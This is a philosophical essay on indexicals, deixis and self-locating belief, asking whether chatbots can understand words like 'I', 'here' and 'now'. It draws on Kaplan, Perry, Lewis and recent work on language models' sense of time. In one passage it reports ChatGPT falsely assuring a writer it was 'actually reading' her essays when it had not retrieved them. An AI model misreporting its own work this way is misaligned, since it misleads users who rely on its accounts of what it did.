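# Whether an AI system with a very different point of view can understand perspective-dependent human language

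## How the meaning of words depends on who says them, when and where

Perspective-dependent language consists of the words and sentences whose meaning on an occasion depends on someone's identity, time, place, orientation or experience. "I left it here yesterday, to the left of that one" is made up almost entirely of such language. Someone standing beside the speaker can easily follow it, but someone who finds it on an unsigned, undated note can't tell who left what, or where, despite knowing every word. Philosophers and linguists have studied such language for decades with human speakers in mind. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and companies usually train them further to answer as assistants. They now hold conversations with people but have no body in the room and no calendar to check, which raises the new question of whether they can understand what people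 mean by "here", "now", "left" or "tasty".

To understand the note, a reader has to know a lot that it doesn't state. The reader needs to know who wrote it to interpret "I", and what the writer and reader were already talking about to interpret "it". "Here" depends on where the note was written and roughly how large an area the writer means, which could be a shelf or a city. "Yesterday" depends on the date of writing, and "to the left of" depends on the direction from which one is looking. To interpret "that one", the reader needs a pointing finger, a glance or some other clue to what the writer had in mind.

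### Kinds of perspective-dependent language

Philosophers use the term "indexical" for a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who says it, where and when. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* distinguishes indexicals from ambiguous words. A listener who hears "bank" picks from a short list of meanings, whereas "you" has a single meaning but can refer to anybody.

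Of the words for persons, "I" has the referent most firmly fixed by context. *Demonstratives* (1977), by the American philosopher David Kaplan, is the starting point for most later work on the subject. It classes "I" as a pure indexical, meaning that the rules of the language and the context determine the referent without help from gestures or intentions. A man who says "I" while pointing at his neighbour, or while convinced that he is Napoleon, still refers to himself. The referent of "you" is a little less fixed, because it seems to depend partly on whom the speaker intends to address. "He" and "she" can also be used without any dependence on perspective, as in "Every young boy thinks that he will go to school", where "he" refers to no particular boy.

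Time words include "now", "today", "yesterday" and, on many accounts, the tenses of verbs. Their rules are simple, but people use them flexibly. In "Today we ride in automobiles", "today" covers much more than one day. Kaplan also mentions the answering machine that plays "I am not here now", where "now" means the time when the caller hears the message, not when it was recorded. The place word "here" can refer to the speaker's location, as in "I am in here", or to a place the speaker points out, as in "In two weeks, I will be here", said while pointing to a city on a map.

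When someone points at a map and says "here", the word is a demonstrative, an indexical whose reference also depends on pointing, attention or intention. The standard examples are "this" and "that". Kaplan calls a demonstrative incomplete if nothing like this accompanies it, and even a gesture can fail, as when someone points at two intertwined vines and says "that vine". If only one man is running for the door, "Stop that man" is clear without a gesture. Philosophers still disagree about what fixes the referent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kaplan first held that it was the pointing gesture and later that it was the intention behind it. Howard Wettstein holds that it is the cues a competent, attentive listener would take the speaker to be using, and Jeffrey King requires both the intention and a listener who could recognise it. The disagreement matters for machines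 because a listener needs some grasp of the speaker's mind if private intentions fix the referent, rather than the ability to read public cues.

The meaning of direction words can depend on which way a person faces. "To the left of that one" may mean the speaker's left, the listener's left or, if the thing is a chair or a car, its own left. A system of directions centred on a viewer is called an egocentric frame. "Come" can describe motion towards the listener, as in "Can I come to your party?" Goddard (1997), in *The semantics of coming and going*, argues that the common definitions of "come" as motion towards the speaker and "go" as motion away from her are too crude, and proposes a more complex meaning for each. Linguists call most of these phenomena deixis. Fillmore's (1997) lectures on deixis also cover references to parts of the conversation itself ("the previous paragraph") and forms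 that reflect the social situation, such as the choice between two words for "you" in French.

"Tasty" and "fun" depend on experience, and it is less clear how to describe this dependence. One approach treats "The soup is tasty" as saying something like "The soup is tasty to me", so two speakers who use the sentence say different things. Peter Lasersohn, whose view the encyclopedia also reports, holds that they say the same thing and that its truth varies with the judge, the person whose tastes count. The way people report speech gives his view some support. If Smith says "I am hungry", Jones cannot correctly report this as "Smith said that I am hungry", but if Smith says "The soup is tasty", Jones can report that Smith said the soup is tasty. This test for indexicals is controversial. On either account, anyone who wants to know whether the soup is tasty has to know whose tastes count.

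### Context, character and content

Kaplan's theory explains how a sentence can keep one meaning in everybody's mouth and still say something different each time. A context, in his sense, is the speaker, time, place and world of an utterance, taken together. The character of an expression is the constant rule that competent speakers know, for instance that "I" refers to whoever says or writes it. The content is what the speaker says in that context. One can write the two kinds of meaning as two functions, where a circumstance is a possible state of the world at a time:

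- character: context → content
- content: circumstance → true or false

Suppose that Mary reached Lisbon on Monday and John reached Oslo on Sunday, and that each of them says "I arrived here yesterday".

| Context | Content | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, in Lisbon, on Tuesday | Mary arrived in Lisbon on Monday | True |
| Mary, in Lisbon, on Wednesday | Mary arrived in Lisbon on Tuesday | False |
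| John, in Oslo, on Tuesday | John arrived in Oslo on Monday | False |

The character is the same in every row. To repeat on Wednesday what she said on Tuesday, Mary has to change her words to "I arrived here the day before yesterday". Kaplan credits the observation to the logician Gottlob Frege, who noted that a person must replace "today" with "yesterday" to say the same thing a day later.

The context thus settles what the speaker says, and the circumstance settles whether it is true. "I am here now" shows why a theory must keep the two separate. The sentence is true whenever someone says it, but it is not a necessary truth, since the speaker could have stayed at home. Earlier theorists, including Kaplan, had used a single list (w, x, p, t) of a world, a person, a place and a time, and asked at which lists a sentence is true. If the lists include cases where person x is not at place p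 at time t, the theory wrongly treats "I am here now" as something a speaker could say falsely. If the theorist excludes those cases, the sentence is true at every remaining list, but then so is "Necessarily, I am here now", which is false. Using two lists solves the problem, because the list for the context must put the speaker at the place of speaking but the list for the circumstance need not.

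A person can follow the rules for "here" and "now" without knowing which place or time she is referring to. Kaplan imagines a kidnapped heiress locked in the trunk of a car, who doesn't know where she is or what time it is. When she thinks "It is quiet here now", "here" still refers to the place she is in and "now" to the moment she has the thought.

### Perry's supermarket

Character matters for what people do as well as for what they say. The best-known demonstration is in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), by another American philosopher, John Perry. He describes following a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor, up one side of a tall counter and down the other, to find the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with every lap, but he never caught up. When he finally realised that he was the shopper he was chasing, he stopped and straightened the sack in his own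 cart.

Some change in Perry's beliefs must explain the change in his behaviour, but it is hard to say which. He already believed, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. The new belief can't just be "John Perry is making a mess", because that explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains the indexical "I" again. A more detailed description has the same problem. If he thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, believing that this philosopher was making a mess would make him stop only if he also believed that he was that philosopher. The belief could even be false, if he had forgotten that he had shaved that morning and gone to a different shop, while "I am making a mess" would still be true.

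Perry then imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter. He sees himself in them, doesn't recognise himself, points and says "He is making a mess". The belief he expresses is true and is about John Perry, but it makes him push the cart faster.

The same thing happens with time and place. A professor who has known all morning that the department meeting starts at noon sits still in his office at noon, and gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts now. Two lost campers may agree that every sentence in their guidebook is true and still disagree about where they are. Their case is relevant to any system that has learned about the world from text, because agreeing about the guidebook isn't enough for either camper to know where he is.

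Perry solves the problem by separating what a person believes from the state she is in when she believes it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" share a belief state, and they will all look into their carts. They believe different things, since each belief is about a different shopper. Kaplan makes the same point with an example from Perry, slightly adapted here. Two hikers who each think "A bear is about to attack me" both curl up and keep still, though their thoughts concern different people. If instead both believe that the bear is about to attack the first hiker, the first curls up and the second runs for help. Beliefs about who, when or where one is are called self-locating or "de se" beliefs. Some philosophers model them with centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a marked person and time. More than forty years later, Perry (2022) still maintained in *Are There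 Essential Indexicals?* that there are indexicals of the sort he had described.

### The position of a chatbot

A chatbot takes in text and, if it runs on a vision-language model, images as well. It has no arm to point with and no front or back to give "left" a direction. A photograph has a left and a right, but they depend on the camera's viewpoint. When a user types "Will it rain here tomorrow?", the sentence doesn't name the user's town, and the computers producing the reply may be on another continent. Phrases like "the paragraph above" are an exception, because that paragraph is in the input and the model has as direct access to it as any reader.

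One model also holds many conversations at once. Copies of the same network run on many machines, and a single thread (one continuing conversation and its stored record) may move between machines from one reply to the next. Kaplan's contexts put one agent in one place at one time, so it is not obvious what to enter as the agent and the place for a chatbot, and there is a separate dispute about what its "I" refers to.

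The strangest part of an AI model's position is its relation to time. Developers train the model on text that ends at a cutoff date, and people then use it for months or years while its internal settings stay the same. Perry's example of Rip Van Winkle fits this case, although Perry was writing about people. Ordinarily a person's belief states change as time passes, from "The meeting will begin" to "The meeting is beginning" to "The meeting has begun". Rip Van Winkle slept for twenty years and woke with his belief states unchanged, so many beliefs that had been true, such as that he was a young man, were now false.

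A language model can have more than one internal sense of the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models on several tasks that each depend on the current year in a different way. The models' answers tended to agree across tasks, but different internal mechanisms produced them. The paper distinguishes an associative notion of the year, which a model absorbs from the bulk of its training text, from a declarative notion, which it acquires in later training. Existing methods for updating the declarative notion left the associative one largely unchanged. Teaching a model to state the right year therefore does not necessarily change the year on which its other behavior is based.

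A chatbot gets its information about the present from its input. The March 2026 version of Anthropic's *System prompts* explained that the company's website and mobile apps give the chatbot Claude the current date at the start of every conversation, in a block of instructions called the system prompt. Those prompts do not apply to programs that call the model directly, so the developers of such programs have to supply the date themselves.

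A date at the start of a conversation does not tell the model how much time passes between later messages. In an ordinary chat, the model computes nothing between messages, so it cannot distinguish a two-minute pause from a two-month pause unless something in the input marks the difference. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) presents a test based on this limitation. The test puts a timestamp on every message and compares versions of each conversation that differ only in the gap before the last question.

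Many models check the time when an answer depends on it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) had users return to an old conversation after a break, with a clock available to the model as a tool. When the user did not mention the date, the four models whose reasoning the researchers could read called the clock in 157 of 168 responses. A fifth, Qwen3-VL-Plus, called it once in 42 turns. In a separate test that spelled out all the dates, Qwen3-VL-Plus correctly answered all 14 questions about the interval between two dates, but it recognised a past date as past in only 1 of 14 cases. This is a little like Perry's professor, who knew what time the meeting started but stayed in his chair. The other four models can evidently detect that an answer depends on the present time, but consulting a clock does not by itself settle whether a model has anything like the professor's thought that the meeting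 starts now.

People also rely on clocks, and the heiress in the trunk has less information about her surroundings than most chatbots receive. But she can feel the car move, and she gets hungrier as the hours pass. A chatbot has no such bodily cues when its input leaves out the date.

### Three senses of "understand"

Whether a chatbot in this position understands perspective-dependent language depends on what counts as understanding, and people who argue about it often have different abilities in mind. Perry's supermarket example is enough to distinguish them. Suppose a shop assistant overhears Perry twice. First he looks in the mirror and says "He is making a mess". Later, after discovering that he is the one making it, he says "I am making a mess".

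**Working out the reference** is identifying the person, time, place or thing a speaker means. An assistant who can do only this would write "John Perry is making a mess" in his notebook after both of Perry's remarks, and he would be right both times. But he couldn't tell from the notebook that Perry will speed up after the first remark and stop after the second.

**Tracking the attitude** means representing what the speaker believes about her own position and predicting what she will do. A more perceptive assistant notices that Perry takes the man in the mirror for somebody else, so he expects Perry to continue the chase. After the second remark, he expects Perry to stop. The assistant has no cart, and he can predict all this without believing that he himself is making a mess or feeling any urge to look into a cart.

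**Having the thought oneself** means being in the same kind of state about one's own position or experience. A shopper in another town who sees sugar behind her own cart and thinks "I am making a mess" has the thought in this sense. She has never heard of Perry, so she has not worked out whom he meant or predicted what he will do. Since having the thought can occur without the other two achievements, it is not simply a higher grade of them.

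The example obscures one difference between the perceptive assistant and a chatbot. The assistant is not thinking "I am making a mess" when he guesses what Perry will do, but he has had such thoughts before, about spilled milk or a muddy floor, and may be drawing on them. A chatbot that makes the same prediction may have reached it from text alone. The main views disagree about whether this difference matters, and for which of the three achievements.

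## The view that knowing the public rules of language is enough

On one view, the difference between the shop assistant and the chatbot doesn't matter, because the rules for perspective-dependent words are public. The word "I" refers to whoever is speaking or writing, so anyone who knows that rule and knows who the speaker is can tell who "I" is, whatever their own position. For example, a historian might open a letter headed "Vienna, 3 May 1912" and read "I arrived here yesterday". If she can read the signature, she knows who arrived in Vienna on 2 May 1912, even though she wasn't alive then and may never have been to Vienna.

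No two people share a position, yet people regularly understand each other's "I", so understanding the word can't require being in the speaker's position. A listener's own position can even get in the way. A historian reading a letter would go wrong if she took "yesterday" to mean the day before she opened it. On this view, a chatbot that receives the letter as text is in the historian's situation. It needs the rule for each word, which is the same for everyone, and the facts about the context, which the heading and signature supply.

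### Recorded messages and the time of "now"

The simple rule that "now" refers to the time of the utterance isn't precise enough. Suppose Anna records the answering machine greeting "I am not here now" at nine on Monday, sitting beside her telephone, and Ben calls at three on Thursday, when she is out. The greeting would be false if "now" referred to nine on Monday, because Anna was there, but it is true of the time of Ben's call.

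Changing the rule so that "now" refers to the time when somebody hears or reads the word would give the wrong result for a postcard. If Anna writes "It is snowing here now" and Ben reads it after the snow has melted, she has not told him anything false. The reader has to know what kind of message it is and which time "now" conventionally refers to in such messages. Someone who holds the public-rules view can accept this, since the conventions for greetings and postcards are public too. It would be a bigger problem for the view if the time depended on what Anna privately had in mind.

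A chatbot's "now" raises the same problem. Suppose a chatbot writes "The museum is now closed for repairs". The information may come from training text that is a year old, the model produces the sentence today, and the user may reread it next month. "Now" could refer to any of these times. If we read the sentence as we would a friend's message, "now" means the day of the reply, and the sentence is false if the museum had reopened by then.

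We can at least ask Anna what she meant by her greeting. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, compare chatbots with older automatic text, such as railway signs that report the current state of the service and form letters from a bank. The designers of those systems decided in advance what the messages would convey. Even so, "you" in the bank's letter refers to a customer the designers never met, much as "you" in "Jesus loves you" on a billboard refers to whichever motorist drives past. No chatbot designer decided that a particular reply should refer to a particular thing. The same must be true of times, so a designer's intention can't settle what "now" refers to in the sentence about the museum. If anything settles it, it is the conventions that readers bring to a chat.

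### Perry's shopper and the parcel for Orwell

Perry's supermarket case is the main challenge to the idea that rules and context are enough. It seems to show that "I am making a mess" expresses something that "John Perry is making a mess" leaves out. If so, a listener who knows only whom "I" refers to has missed it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that the case doesn't show that indexicals have any such special role.

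They begin with the fact that Perry's explanation of why he stopped fails if one replaces "I" with his name. But ordinary names behave the same way. A hotel porter with a parcel for George Orwell might know that Eric Blair is sitting in the lobby, yet stay at his desk until he learns that Eric Blair is George Orwell. Replacing one name with the other ruins the explanation of why he then gets up, though neither name is an indexical. Philosophers call this opacity, meaning that swapping two names for the same thing can turn a true report of someone's beliefs into a false one. Frege had already asked how it could be news to anyone that the morning star is the evening star, when both names refer to the same planet.

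Cappelen and Dever treat Perry's discovery as another case of Frege's puzzle, in which someone knows something under one name but not another. They argue that this puzzle, which they don't claim to have solved, is about names and thoughts in general, so it gives no reason to set "I" apart.

Tomis Kapitan, who reviewed *The Inessential Indexical* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that this covers every case. He describes someone with poor short-term memory who floats in a large, dark, weightless chamber and thinks, "It is quiet here now." Unlike the porter, who needed to connect two names for one man, this person has no second name for the place or the time, and so has nothing to connect.

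### Explaining action without "I"

Even if opacity is a general problem, "I" might still be special because of its connection with action. In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) return to an example from their book, in which François ducks under a table to avoid a bullet, and compare two explanations of what he does.

| | Explanation with "I" | Explanation without "I" |
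|---|---|---|
| Belief | François is about to be shot, and I am François, so I am about to be shot | François is about to be shot |
| Desire | That I not be shot | That François not be shot |
| Belief | If I duck under the table, I will not be shot | If François ducks under the table, he will not be shot |
| Action | I duck under the table | François ducks under the table |

Cappelen and Dever's opponents hold that every explanation like the one on the right is incomplete because it leaves out an indexical thought. This is a claim about all possible actions, so a single exception would refute it. Some of Cappelen and Dever's examples explain an action without including any thought about the agent. Herman sees that his daughter Nora is in danger, wants her not to be hurt, believes she will be safe if the door is closed, and closes it. According to Cappelen and Dever, he doesn't need to think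 about Herman, or even to think that Nora is Herman's daughter.

An obvious difficulty for the explanation without "I" is that two people with the same beliefs can act differently. Suppose Anais is in the room and also believes that François is about to be shot, that ducking would save him, and that he ought to be saved. She runs for help and he ducks. Cappelen and Dever explain the difference with their Action Inventory Model. Each agent has an inventory of the actions she can perform, and an intention leads to action only when it matches something in the inventory. "François ducks" is in François's inventory but not in Anais's, so only he ducks, and neither of them has to think about the inventory.

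Cappelen and Dever say in their 2017 paper that the model was only a proof of concept, and they add other imaginary agents. The most relevant to AI is Robbie the Robot, which combines satellite positioning with cameras and microphones to build a map whose coordinates start from the centre of the earth. The map includes the robot itself as one more object, labelled "R". When the program "put book on table" runs, Robbie finds the book closest to R, reduces the distance between R and the book, and moves its limbs until the book is on the table. The designers then add goals, in the form of maps of how the world should be. Cappelen and Dever say that Robbie now acts without any belief about which object it is.

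A sceptic might reply that R is just "I" under another name, since the designers gave it a role that no other label has. The program measures distances from R and moves R's limbs. Cappelen and Dever answer that if "first-personal" just means whatever is enough to produce action, then their opponents are right by definition and have said nothing interesting. They also warn against assuming that agents must represent everything their success depends on. A baseball player catches a fly ball by running so that a certain rate of change stays constant, but he needn't have beliefs about rates of change.

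The philosopher Ruth Millikan had already described something like the label R in 1990. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* explains, she thinks people each have an "active self-name", a mental name for someone whose behaviour they know how to control directly. They may express it in speech as "I", but unlike an indexical, it refers to the same person in every context. If Millikan is right, Perry stops because of practical know-how attached to a name, and Robbie has at least a simple version of that know-how.

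Ofra Magidor makes a related argument against a different conclusion that philosophers have drawn from cases like Perry's. Andreas Stokke separates two claims that people often treat as one: that action requires self-locating thoughts, and that such thoughts require a new theory of belief. In an abstract for the *Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium*, Magidor calls the second claim part of "the myth of the de se". Her main target is the philosopher David Lewis, who argued that a theory of belief has to replace ordinary possible worlds with centred ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also has an answer to the puzzle about action. When Jack and Jill run away, Jack lifts Jack's legs and Jill lifts Jill's, and the way their bodies work can explain that difference even if they believe the same things.

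### Replies from Bermúdez, Ninan and Torre

José Luis Bermúdez defends the claim that the explanation of François's action is incomplete without "I". He argues that an explanation can't be complete if someone could have all the beliefs and desires it lists and still not act. François could believe that François is about to be shot, want François not to be shot, and still stay in his chair because he thinks he is somebody else.

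Cappelen and Dever reply that this objection doesn't apply to the example of Herman and Nora, because the explanation never refers to Herman, so he can't fail to recognise himself in it. They also think Bermúdez sets too high a standard for explanations. If Alex wants water and believes there is water in the glass, that explains why she picks it up. She would have left it alone if she had believed that lifting it would cause the torture of everyone on earth, but a complete explanation needn't include a belief about torture. They regard mistaken identity as another abnormal condition that ordinary explanations can ignore.

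But mistaken identity, or not knowing that a description fits oneself, is much less strange than the belief about torture. Bermúdez asks why someone would collect a raffle prize if it had never occurred to him that he might have won. People who hear the winning number usually have to check their own ticket before they go to the desk. Cappelen and Dever may be right that Herman can close a door without thinking of himself, but the raffle example suggests that many everyday actions depend on finding out that one is the person in question.

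Dilip Ninan objects to the Action Inventory Model. Only François can perform the action "François ducks" in the ordinary way, but he and Anais can both duck. Since ducking is in both their inventories of available actions, the inventories don't explain why only one of them ducks. Cappelen and Dever respond that there are many ways to sort actions into types, and that no theory predicts all of them from beliefs and desires. They claim only that agents with the same beliefs, desires and available actions will do the same thing when the action is described in full, as "François ducks". They think this is enough for everyday predictions and explanations of what people do.

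Ninan's comparison of two people also gives some reason to doubt the comparison with Frege. A second porter with the same parcel and the same beliefs about Orwell and Blair, under the same names, will get up too. But Anais doesn't duck even if she has all of François's beliefs under the same names. So the difference between her and François, unlike the difference in the lobby, doesn't seem to be a matter of which name each of them uses.

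Stephan Torre also challenges the model by asking what happens if Anais has the magical power to make François duck but doesn't know it. The action is then in her inventory, and she has every reason to perform it, but she presumably won't. Torre concludes that an agent must believe that the action is one she herself can perform, which is a first-person belief. Cappelen and Dever object that people sometimes do things they believe they can't do, as when an exhausted runner who is sure she won't finish an ultramarathon keeps going and finishes. François might likewise duck without believing he can. They suggest that the difference is habit, since he is used to ducking and Anais has never practised magic, but they admit that some mystery remains. Their answer weakens the requirement that agents believe in their own abilities. It is less convincing as an answer to Perry, because François may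 still be the only one of the two who thinks "I am about to be shot".

A similar argument about time may be stronger. In 2019 work also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Morgan rejects Bermúdez's argument, partly because Bermúdez hasn't ruled out Millikan's active self-names. But he thinks a parallel argument about "now" succeeds, since no mental name could plausibly function as a thought about the present. A person can attach practical know-how to a name for herself and keep using it, as Robbie could with the label R, but a name for the present moment is out of date a moment later.

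All of this concerns what an agent needs in order to act. The historian with the letter from Vienna can still work out who arrived and when, even if the writer needed an "I" thought to board the train.

### Meaning without a mind

The public-rules view also applies to what a chatbot writes. Many philosophers hold that a sentence has meaning only if someone intends to communicate with it, so the output of a chatbot without such intentions would be meaningless. Stone and Stojnić think chatbots probably lack these intentions, but they reject the requirement. On their view, if Claude writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary English meaning and is true. They leave open whether Claude itself means anything by it.

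They argue that even in human speech, what words mean can differ from what the speaker intends. In their example, Dr X wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at six o'clock. He points at Room 9 and says "She should receive her medication in two hours". But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the doctor's watch stopped an hour ago, at four. A nurse who medicates Jane at seven has followed his instructions, although he was thinking of another patient and another time. Here the public situation determines what both "she" and "in two hours" refer to.

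Dr X still has intentions when he speaks, even if they don't match his words. Someone who thinks meaning depends on intentions could say that mistakes like his are possible only because speakers usually mean what they say. Stone and Stojnić's other main example is a conversation with ChatGPT. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked it to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised them and assured her that it was "actually reading them", although it had not retrieved them. A critic who calls this claim false has to take "them" to refer to Guinzburg's essays and the rest of the sentence to have its usual meaning. So even people who think badly of chatbots rely on the public rules when they explain what went wrong.

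On this account, a chatbot can produce a meaningful sentence without understanding anything. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, accept that chatbots produce meaningful language, but also make the much stronger claim that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when a user asks it for the capital of France. From these observations and assumptions about how mental capacities depend on one another, they argue that ChatGPT has a full set of mental capacities, including beliefs and desires.

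Cappelen and Dever spend much of their case answering sceptics. They respond to the claim that a language model is just autocomplete by pointing out that a hundred-dollar bill is woven linen and cotton, yet nobody concludes that it is just linen and cotton and therefore worthless. They respond to examples of models' strange mistakes by pointing out that children also give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet their parents don't conclude that they have no minds. Later in the book, they discuss eight things that ChatGPT supposedly lacks, including a body and any grounding of its words in the world.

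These replies rebut some bad arguments against understanding, but they don't add evidence for it. The positive case rests heavily on the opening observation, which Cappelen and Dever spend a chapter defending. We can observe that the answer "Paris" is correct, but the sceptic disputes that we can also observe that the system understood the question. Stone and Stojnić mention ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple pattern matching to turn people's remarks into questions. Its users felt that they were talking to a sympathetic listener, so a user's impression that a system has understood her is weak evidence that it has. The capital of France is also an easy case, because the answer doesn't depend on who asks or where, so "Will it rain here tomorrow?" would be a better test.

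### Reference and the other two senses

The view supports one of the three senses of understanding, which is working out what an expression refers to. A listener can do this without a position of its own, but it needs the context and the conventions for that kind of message. For words such as "that", knowing the rules is enough only if public cues, rather than the speaker's private intentions, determine what the word refers to.

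Tracking the attitude takes more than the rules, though they help. A listener who notices that Perry has switched from "he" to "I" can tell that something in his thinking has changed. But the rule for "I" doesn't include the fact that people who think "I am making a mess" tend to look into their own carts. If Cappelen and Dever are right about François, one can state this fact about people entirely in the third person, and a system without a first-person perspective could learn it.

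Knowing the public rules of language doesn't guarantee that an AI system itself has the thoughts that perspective-dependent sentences express. Cappelen and Dever doubt that there is a special kind of first-person thought to have. But if Morgan is right about time, an agent that has to do something at noon needs to think that it is noon now, and knowing the rule for the word "now" doesn't give it that thought.

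## The view that understanding requires beliefs about one's own position

Morgan's argument about noon concerns beliefs about one's own position, which knowledge of the rules leaves out. Perry's professor knew what "now" means and when the meeting started, but he got up only when he came to believe that it was starting now. On a functional view, this is a belief about his own position because of its causes and effects. Clocks and bells cause it, and together with his wish to attend the meeting, it makes him stand up.

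Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, takes beliefs and desires to be whatever states fill the causal roles that everyday psychology describes. He was writing about people, and in one passage about a cat. But if filling such a role is enough, a state in a computer's memory could be a belief just as a state in a brain can, and a machine could have a perspective without a body.

Beliefs about one's own position also seem to matter for understanding other people. Suppose a woman on a crowded bus tells a man "You're standing on my foot", and he concludes only that the tallest passenger is standing on a woman's foot. He is the tallest passenger, so he has correctly worked out who "you" refers to. But if he doesn't realise that he is the tallest passenger, he has missed what she was trying to tell him, and he won't move.

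### Lewis's two gods

Lewis imagines two gods who live in the same world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Yet neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that they may see every part of their world equally well, and so can't tell where they are looking from.

If one of the two gods found out that he lived on the tallest mountain, he would know more than he does now, even though he already knows every fact about the world. Lewis concludes that some knowledge isn't knowledge of what the world is like. The god would be ascribing to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain, which the other god lacks.

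Some philosophers would object that there is a fact the gods don't know. They believe there could be a second world exactly like the first except that the gods have traded places, so a god who doesn't know which mountain he is on doesn't know which of these worlds he lives in. Lewis grants for the sake of argument that the second world is possible, and supposes that the god knows he isn't in it. His own world still has two mountains, and for all he knows he could be on either.

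Unlike the gods, people can usually work out who and where they are, because they can look around. Lewis borrows a case from Perry about Rudolf Lingens, who has lost his memory and is wandering through the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed description of the library, but he still doesn't know who or where he is. The books can help him only in combination with what he sees. If he learns from them that only Lingens, on the sixth floor, is in surroundings like those in front of him, he can conclude that he is Lingens and that he is on the sixth floor. A machine that had read the whole library but received no information about its own situation couldn't draw such a conclusion, however much more it read.

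### Centred worlds

Lewis compares factual knowledge to a map without a "you are here" dot, which is incomplete but not wrong. A centred world adds the dot. It is a pair ⟨w, x⟩, where w is a possible world and x is an individual in it at a particular moment. An ordinary proposition is the set of worlds where it is true. A belief about one's own position has a set of centred worlds as its content.

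Ordinary propositions fit into this scheme as a special case. A set p of centred worlds expresses one if it never separates two inhabitants of the same world:

- for every world w and all individuals x and y in w, ⟨w, x⟩ is in p if and only if ⟨w, y⟩ is in p.

*Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (Chen 2020) follows the philosopher Andy Egan in calling such sets "boring". The interesting sets include only some of a world's inhabitants.

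For example, a computer might be running two programs, or processes, which its operating system has numbered 4127 and 5310. One of them is filling the disk. In world w₁ it is 4127, and in world w₂ it is 5310. Pairing each world with each process gives four centred worlds.

| Centred world | "Process 4127 is filling the disk" | "I am process 4127" | "I am filling the disk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨w₁, 4127⟩ | True | True | True |
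| ⟨w₁, 5310⟩ | True | False | False |
| ⟨w₂, 4127⟩ | False | True | False |
| ⟨w₂, 5310⟩ | False | False | True |

The first sentence is boring in Egan's sense, since its truth depends only on the world. The other two are self-locating.

Suppose an AI agent is running as one of these processes and has no information about which one it is or which one is filling the disk. It gives each centred world a probability of 1/4, so the probability of "I am filling the disk" is 1/2. Then it reads in a log that process 4127 is responsible. That rules out w₂ and leaves two centred worlds with a probability of 1/2 each, but "I am filling the disk" is true in only one of them, so its probability is still 1/2. It would also have stayed at 1/2 if the agent had learned its own number without seeing the log. Learning both leaves only ⟨w₁, 4127⟩ and raises the probability to 1.

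Lewis points out that decision theory needs almost no change to work with centred worlds. Probabilities and values attach to centred worlds instead of whole ones. He illustrates the need for this with a later stage of Lingens's search. Lingens now knows he is either on the sixth floor at Stanford, where the way out is down, or on a low floor of the Widener library, where the way out is up. He has also read that each library has a lost amnesiac in it. If both men go down, the one at Stanford gets out and the one at Widener doesn't. That single world is good for one man and bad for the other, so Lingens couldn't use one score for the whole world to judge how good it would be for him.

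### How self-locating beliefs guide action

Perry and Lewis describe these beliefs differently, but both use them to explain behaviour. Both discuss Heimson, a madman who believes he is David Hume. Suppose Heimson's head is in the same state as Hume's was, in every way that matters to what he believes. Lewis says the two men believe the same thing, since each ascribes to himself the property of being Hume, and only Hume is right. Perry says they share a belief state but believe different things, one about Hume and one about Heimson. Lewis thinks Perry's account works as well as his own but is more complicated. On both accounts, what the two men share explains their behaviour.

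Ninan (2019), in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, uses Perry's bear example to show why this shared element can't be an ordinary proposition. A bear is chasing Al. He believes "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", and he wants it to leave, so we expect him to roll up. We expect this because of a general law that anyone with this belief and desire will tend to roll up. If what Al believes is an ordinary proposition, true or false for everyone alike, then his friend Betty can believe it too, perhaps in the form "If Al rolls up in a ball, the bear will leave". She also wants the bear to leave, so by the same law we should expect her to roll up too, which would be odd. Rewording her belief as "If you roll up", said to Al, or as "If the man in the red hat rolls up" doesn't solve the problem.

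This bears on Cappelen and Dever's claim that Perry's case is just another puzzle about names. Ninan's counterpart to their hotel porter is Diane, who wants to visit Mark Twain's grave but knows the grave in Elmira only as Samuel Clemens's. Carl, who knows it as Twain's, goes to Elmira, and Diane would go too if she also believed that Twain's grave is there. No similar change would work for Al, because no belief that another person could have is both true in the same circumstances as his and likely to lead to the same action. Ninan says he has made this difference plausible but has not proved it. He also leaves open whether every action needs a self-locating belief. Cappelen and Dever mainly attack that claim, so his argument could succeed even if they are right about Herman closing the door.

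In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (2021), a revised version of her 1990 paper, Millikan argues against an inner "I" on the grounds that an indexical doesn't itself signify how the listener is related to the thing it refers to. In one of her examples, repeated by Jurić (2022) in *The Essential Indexical and Self-Consciousness*, someone calls "Here!" in a dark room. A listener who is deaf in one ear and can't tell where the sound came from learns nothing useful from the word. An inner sign that guides action has to supply this relation, and Millikan's active self-name does so through its connection to what a person can do.

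If she is right, a machine needs a sign for itself that is connected to its own controls in the right way, and it doesn't need an inner word whose reference changes from speaker to speaker.

### Process 4127

Perry's supermarket example has a close parallel in software. Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's server, and the disk starts to fill up. The agent searches for the cause and writes a detailed record of each step to the same disk. It reads in a log that process 4127 is filling the disk, so it sends 4127 a request to stop. Nothing changes, so the agent records the failure at length and searches harder, which fills the disk faster. Finally, it looks up the number of the process it is running in, finds that it is 4127, and stops writing.

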